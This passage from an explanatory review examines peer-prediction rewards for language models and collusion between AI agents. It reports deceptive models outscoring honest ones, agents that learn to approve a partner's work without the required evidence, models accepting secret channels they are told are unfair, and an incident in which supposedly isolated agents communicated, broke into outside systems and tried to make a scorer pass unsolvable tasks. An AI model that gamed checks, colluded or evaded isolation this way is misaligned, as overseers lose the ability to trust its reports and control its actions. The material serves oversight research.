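Based on the figures, this recovered closer to half of the drop, although the researchers describe it as most. Almost all of the improvement came in the first 3,200 steps. In the comparison runs, a model judge chose the pairs by scoring each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the tiny expert led to higher accuracy than either a judge of the same size or one with seven billion parameters.

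This is good evidence that the score picked out better answers than the judges did, but weaker evidence that peer prediction can teach a model something new. Three of the four participants were answering normally, so the damaged model could recover by imitating what an undamaged copy of itself would have written. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to an ordinary Llama model, its peer-prediction score rose but its accuracy changed little.

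The pairs were set before the repair began, so the model in training could not find and exploit weaknesses in the score. Panels and single judges that failed in longer runs had also looked sound at the start.

### Why a weaker expert can do better

In a second set of experiments, the researchers measured how well the scores separated honest from deceptive answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 0.135 to 7 billion. In each test, the participants were copies of one model and differed only in whether their prompts asked for honest or deceptive answers.

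The separation improved as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, and remained good when they were more than 100 times its size. An ordinary judge got worse as it became relatively smaller, and when deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size, its scores predicted honesty worse than random guessing. The researchers saw the same pattern with a model that had become deceptive through reinforcement learning from human feedback, without being told to deceive.

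They attribute this to a strong expert's ability to work out much of the target's answer without a hint. If the expert already gives that answer a probability of 0.9, even a perfect hint can raise its log-probability by only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. If the initial probability is 0.25, a hint can raise the log-probability by up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a misleading hint can also do more damage. The expert has to understand how one answer bears on another, but doesn't have to judge whether either is right.

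This cannot continue indefinitely, because an expert with no ability at all would give every source a score near 0. The experts also differed in model family as well as size, since the two smallest were SmolLM models and the others were Qwen2.5 models. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, which brings ground truth back into the method. The scoring is also slower than ordinary judging. Evaluating two 8B participants on the full set of questions took 20 to 80 GPU-hours, while judging one took 10 to 30.

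The result is less encouraging when participants of the same size also act as each other's experts. This is the unfavourable end of the range, where the expert already predicts much of what it sees.

### When half the group deceives

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion, and report initial tests with one, two or three deceptive participants out of four. The participants were 8B Llama models and the expert was Mistral-7B. A single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants. When two or three participants were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones, so training on the highest-scoring answers would have taught deception.

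Sharing a prompt and a model was enough to make the deceivers' false answers predict each other, without any secret agreement. Qiu and colleagues criticize majority voting for relying on a truthful majority, but with this expert their own score needed one too.

A smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. Honest participants generally outscored deceptive ones, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have scored by switching between honesty and deception while the others did not change. Overall, participants scored higher in this comparison when honest, even with three deceivers.

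The theorem uses the second comparison, because it is about whether a participant gains by changing its own answer. The training method uses the first, because it ranks answers from different participants. A deceptive participant's answer could therefore be the preferred one in a training pair even if that participant would have done better by being honest.

### Shared mistakes predict each other

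Honest models can cause the same problem. Suppose three of four participants give the same wrong answer, W, and the fourth gives the correct answer, C. The expert initially gives W and C a probability of 0.4 each. After seeing either answer, it raises that answer's probability to 0.6 and lowers the other's to 0.2.

| Source's answer | Gain from targets that agree | Loss from targets that disagree | Total |
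|---|---|---|---|
| W (wrong) | 2 × 0.41 | 1 × 0.69 | +0.12 |
| C (correct) | None | 3 × 0.69 | −2.08 |

DPO would then train the models to prefer W. An expert that already predicted that most models would answer W would give the mistake little credit, because seeing it again would not change the prediction much. But a weak expert is less likely to predict the misconception. An expert weak enough for honest answers to improve its predictions can therefore also reward a shared error.

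Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of test results and 60% on another. Both rates were at least about double what would be expected by chance. For two closely related Llama models, the rate was 97%. More accurate models had more similar errors, so using more accurate models does not necessarily improve a panel.

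In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

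Peer prediction can reward models for becoming more alike. In the earlier example with two options, participants that were right 80% of the time and made independent errors earned an average of 0.07 per target. If they had the same accuracy but always made the same errors, each answer would completely determine the others and earn ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The first theorem does not exclude this because it assumes each participant's personal answer is fixed. Training can change what the models believe, and the reward then favours shared beliefs whether or not they are true.

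Qiu and colleagues' results by subject are consistent with this concern. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Shared misconceptions could explain the negative correlation, but the researchers did not test this.

### Scores computed during training

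Two other experiments in 2026 kept calculating peer-prediction scores while the models changed. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models with one to two billion parameters answered mathematics problems in turn. Each model saw the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. A score like Qiu and colleagues' measured how much each earlier answer helped predict that reference.

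Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks, and the gains levelled off over five passes through the problems. These gains are weak evidence on peer prediction as a reward, because the method did the opposite of rewarding predictive answers. Each model trained on its own answers, with smaller updates for the more predictive ones. The models also trained on unlabelled questions from the benchmarks used to test them.

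Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested this more directly in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward in GRPO to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. SmolLM3-3B answered each true-or-false question 64 times, with the user's opinion in the prompt. Each time, it also predicted how often people would answer "true". The reward scored each attempt against the others, so it didn't require knowing the correct answers.

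After training, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. GRPO training that rewarded correct answers gave similar results. Each figure comes from one training run and a test of 100 questions, but the small test size alone can't explain such a large drop in changed answers.

Training can also reach a state from which it cannot recover. If all 64 attempts give the same answer and predict it with certainty, every reward is zero and the model stops learning from that question. The reward can favour moving towards this state, because while the answers narrow faster than the predictions, the increasingly common answer is still more common than predicted and earns a positive score.

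In two of Mytsyk and colleagues' runs, the model ended up giving the same answer every time. One run left out the reward for accurate predictions, and the other used the full reward with a different model, Phi-3. A model that always answers "true" never changes its answer under pressure, so it gets a perfect sycophancy score of zero. The researchers detected the collapse because accuracy fell to about 50% on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements. Measuring that accuracy required knowing the correct answers.

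## Collusion between models trained together

Peer prediction assumes that participants do not coordinate, but models that learn together may have a reason to. Collusion is explicit when the players communicate and agree on a plan, and tacit when they learn, without any agreement, to respond to each other in ways that raise their joint reward. Competition law treats the two differently. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that tacit coordination between firms is generally lawful. In training, either kind can defeat the developer's purpose, and tacit collusion is harder to detect because it leaves no messages.

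### When collusion pays

Two models can both gain from colluding only if their combined reward can rise, which is impossible in a two-player constant-sum game. The table below gives average rewards in a contest worth one point, with model A's reward first. Each model either tries to win or holds back.

| | B tries | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A tries | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| A holds back | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

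The two models' rewards always add up to 1, so holding back together doesn't increase their total reward. Either model could gain 0.3 if it stopped holding back.

Suppose two models grade each other's answers, and each model's reward is the mark it receives. An honest mark averages 0.6, and an inflated mark is 1.

| | B marks honestly | B inflates |
|---|---|---|
| A marks honestly | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.6 |
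| A inflates | 0.6, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If both models inflate the marks they give each other, their joint reward rises from 1.2 to 2.0. In a single round, the marks a model gives do not affect its own reward, so it has no immediate reason to inflate them. But if the same weights write and grade the answers, any drift towards generous marking raises the model's own reward. Separate models that meet repeatedly can also learn to mark generously when the other does.

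Contests are also open to collusion if their rules let the players' combined reward vary, for example by awarding fewer total points for a draw than for a win. With three points for a win and one for a draw, equal players who draw 40% of their games average 1.3 points each per game. They would average 1.5 by taking turns to win.

Side penalties have a similar effect. Suppose the one-point contest deducts 0.1 for a long argument, and a long argument beats a short one 80% of the time. Two models average 0.4 points each if both write long arguments and 0.5 if both write short ones. If only one writes a long argument, it averages 0.7, so each model can score higher by breaking an arrangement to keep arguments short.

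Repeated play can remove the incentive to break the arrangement. Suppose that after one model writes a long argument, the other writes long ones in every later round. A model that breaks the arrangement then receives 0.7 once and 0.4 in every later round, instead of 0.5 throughout. If δ is the weight a model gives to the next round's reward relative to the current one, it gains nothing by breaking the arrangement when δ is at least 2/3. Repetition makes no difference if the two models' rewards add up to the same total in every round.

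In games with more than two players, some players can collude against the others even when the total payoff is fixed. If four equally strong players share one point, each gets 0.25 on average, but two who collude might get 0.35 each, leaving the other two with 0.15 each.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to charge more

The clearest case of collusion emerging in training comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices the firms had set in the previous round, so with 15 possible prices, each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries.

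After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + δ · best estimate in the next situation),

where α is the learning rate and δ is 0.95. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They had no instruction to collude and no way to send messages.

If a firm charges p and its rival charges p′, the firm sells

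q = e^((2−p)/0.25) / [e^((2−p)/0.25) + e^((2−p′)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p − 1)q. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is about 1.473 and gives each firm a profit of 0.223. The price that maximises joint profit, 1.925, gives each firm 0.337. If one firm cuts its price from there to 1.66, it earns 0.412 and leaves its rival with 0.200. The firms therefore face the same temptation as the models in the example about long arguments.

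On a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the joint maximum (100%), profits reached 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the main setting, they reached 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The rival then cut its price too, and both returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, the rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the firm that made it, typically by 3% to 4%.

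Two controls support the view that this was tacit collusion. Algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and their profits stayed near the competitive level. When the algorithms gave much less weight to future profits, with δ at 0.35, the gain fell to 16%. The limited choice of prices could account for most of that remaining gain.

### Doubts about the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of these algorithms and reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut. When they then forced one firm to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the frozen strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so the return to high prices would have followed any disturbance.

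These results do not rule out punishment, because a rule could punish every departure from the usual prices. The more serious objection is that cheating could be profitable. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the researchers calculated that the best long-run plan against each rival's frozen strategy raised profit by an average of 17.5%. On this account, prices stayed high because the algorithms stopped experimenting before they found such a plan.

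Calvano and colleagues report that both algorithms were already playing their best replies in about half of the runs, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check covered only one-step changes, although Calvano and colleagues describe a comparison with full best replies. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the best plan gained 10.4%.

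High prices are well established in this simulation, but their cause is not. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise warns against equating prices above the competitive level with collusion. The cause matters for training because a stronger learner might break an arrangement that survives only through lack of exploration, while one sustained by real punishment would be harder to break.

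### Speed and realism

With typical settings, the original algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or nearly a century if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a neural-network method that applies what it learns about one price to similar prices and could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at that rate. One-period price cuts were unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested, and the objection about longer plans applies here too.

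Slow learning is a serious objection for real markets, but much less so for models trained in simulation. Each run by Calvano and colleagues took only a few seconds of computing time.

Frick also cites a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms but did not change significantly when only one station had. This is consistent with collusion, but it does not show that the stations' software learned as the simulated firms did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes simulations in which enough exploration prevented collusion.

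### What prompted language models do

Language models can collude without being trained together. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which language-model agents set collusive prices, divided up markets and coordinated as sellers in auctions. Two studies from 2026 examined how readily prompted models collude.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents with a common goal, such as sharing out software tasks efficiently. It compared teams in which two agents had a private channel with teams that had only a public one. The pair's instructions either stayed the same (the unprompted condition) or told the pair to maximise its own joint reward (the prompted condition). A judge model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

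| Result | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage over its teammates | 58% | 79% |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 11% | 79% |

The 58% is weak evidence because it represents only 11 of 19 models and counts any gain, however small, so chance alone would produce about half. Across all the models, the unprompted pairs' advantage did not rise significantly. The collusion rating rose significantly, by an average of 0.51 points, but some of that increase may reflect ordinary teamwork. One sample message from an unprompted pair only suggests how to avoid duplicating work.

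A larger test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, did find a significant advantage without prompting. The researchers had picked that model because it showed a large effect in the first test, and they present the result as exploratory. The study provides good evidence that many models will favour their own pair when instructed to, but little evidence that they do so unasked.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether models would choose to collude in four-player games, including the bluffing game Liar's Bar. They offered one player a private channel or private strategic advice to share with a partner, and told that player this was unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

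Both of these models often accepted the same tools when the offer did not mention unfairness. Claude took the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time, while Qwen took the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. A player could reasonably see a neutrally worded offer as part of the game, so the answers to the openly unfair offer are more informative. Even those answers depended partly on the instructions. When the prompt no longer told players to maximise their points, GPT-4.1 accepted the advice 14% of the time, down from 100%, though the eight open-weight models answered as before.

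In games between smaller models, the allied pairs coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead. Models given advice for Liar's Bar were told not to challenge their partners, so they were partly following instructions.

None of the models in these two studies received further training, so the results show tendencies that training might strengthen or weaken. Nakamura and colleagues also mention earlier work in which researchers trained pairs of language models to communicate covertly, so training can produce explicit collusion when researchers aim for it.

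A serious incident in July 2026 involved no such instruction. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how supposedly isolated agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation communicated with each other and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR found that the agents were trying to make the scorer pass tasks that could not be solved.

### Training agents to keep checking each other

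Luo and colleagues studied a simpler form of collusion in a game designed by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang. In each of ten episodes, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B work on separate tasks and then review each other's work. They remember the earlier episodes. Under the rules, an agent may approve its partner's work only after receiving the complete log. In the main version, the logs usually run to at least 3,000 characters and the agents can send only about 1,000, so they should always reject the work.

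The game awards 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth. Since the partner's work is correct 87% of the time, approving it without the log earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting it earns 1.3. No agent broke the rule in the first episode. But after the feedback repeatedly marked their rejections as wrong, the agents wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule. Over the ten episodes, both agents approved without the log 65% of the time. Their weights did not change, so they learned this entirely through memory.

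This is collusion in the sense that both agents get more reward while the review no longer serves its purpose. Unlike the pricing algorithms, these agents have no incentive to deviate, because approving brings each a reward no matter what the other does.

A penalty for approving wrong work is a fragile remedy. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with a further loss of λ for approving wrong work. If the partner is right with probability p, approving without evidence still pays unless λ is at least

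(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

This is about 11 when p is 87% and 36 when p is 95%, so the penalty has to grow as the models improve.

The PROVE method instead trains the model with a reward that depends on whether the evidence arrived, which a program checks by comparing texts.

| Did the complete log arrive? | Reward for approving | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
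| No | −1 | 0 |

The agents also earn +1 for getting their own task right and −1 for getting it wrong. Without this reward, task success was 80.8% after four updates, compared with 86.7% for the full method. The complete training run used 192 interactions of six episodes each, and the model was then tested on ten new sequences of tasks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
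| Both agents approved without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Agents solved their own tasks | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Agents approved when the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The last row comes from a version of the game in which the agents could send the whole log, and it shows that the model had not simply learned to reject everything. Even with an untrained partner, the trained model approved without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner did so in 69%.

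This is strong evidence that training can remove a specific kind of collusion, but it comes from one game with one checkable rule. Luo and colleagues note that the method does not cover rules where assessing the evidence takes judgement. They also started from a model that had learned to collude through memory. Training the model's weights on the game's own points would also reward collusion, but the paper does not test how quickly a model would learn to collude that way.

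### Defences

Random pairing works best against habits specific to one pair. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing partners, and the rise in prices above the competitive level shrank by 80%. But the original algorithms learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the time it first took, so changing partners occasionally is not enough.

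Changing partners also doesn't correct a habit the whole group shares, such as generous grading. Anonymity may not help much either, since models in the peer-grading experiments overrated their own answers even when the answers had no names on them.

Using different model families may make coordination harder. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes a pricing experiment in which a faster learner exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. But language models from different companies readily formed alliances in Zeng and Rudzicz's tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1 as its partner for the strategic advice, and 97% of its offers led to an alliance. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers did, because it usually chose Claude, which refused.

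Constant-sum rewards remove the gain from mutual inflation but can encourage models to mark each other too low. Suppose each model's reward is the mark it receives minus the mark it gives. Two models that both inflate now earn 0 each, the same as two honest ones. But a model that gives a mark of 0 to an honest partner earns 0.6, and the partner loses 0.6. Critics in the debate experiments had the same incentive to condemn correct solutions. An independent judge prevents players from marking each other down, though they may then learn to mislead the judge.

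A developer can remove the incentive to inflate marks by checking a sample of them against ground truth. If a model gains 0.4 in return for inflating a mark, and the developer deducts 4 for each inflated mark found, checking slightly more than 10% of marks is enough. This assumes that the model learns from rare penalties and that the developer can establish the truth for the sample.

Checks can also cover what the agents tell each other. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the agents' private channel and verifying their claims both significantly reduced collusion. Limiting the agents' memory also reduced collusion in the review game, but agents often need that memory for long tasks.

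A developer also has to choose what to spot-check. In the review game, 87% of the approvals that agents gave without evidence were correct, so a spot check of the answers alone would miss them. To catch those, the developer has to check whether the reviewer had received the log.
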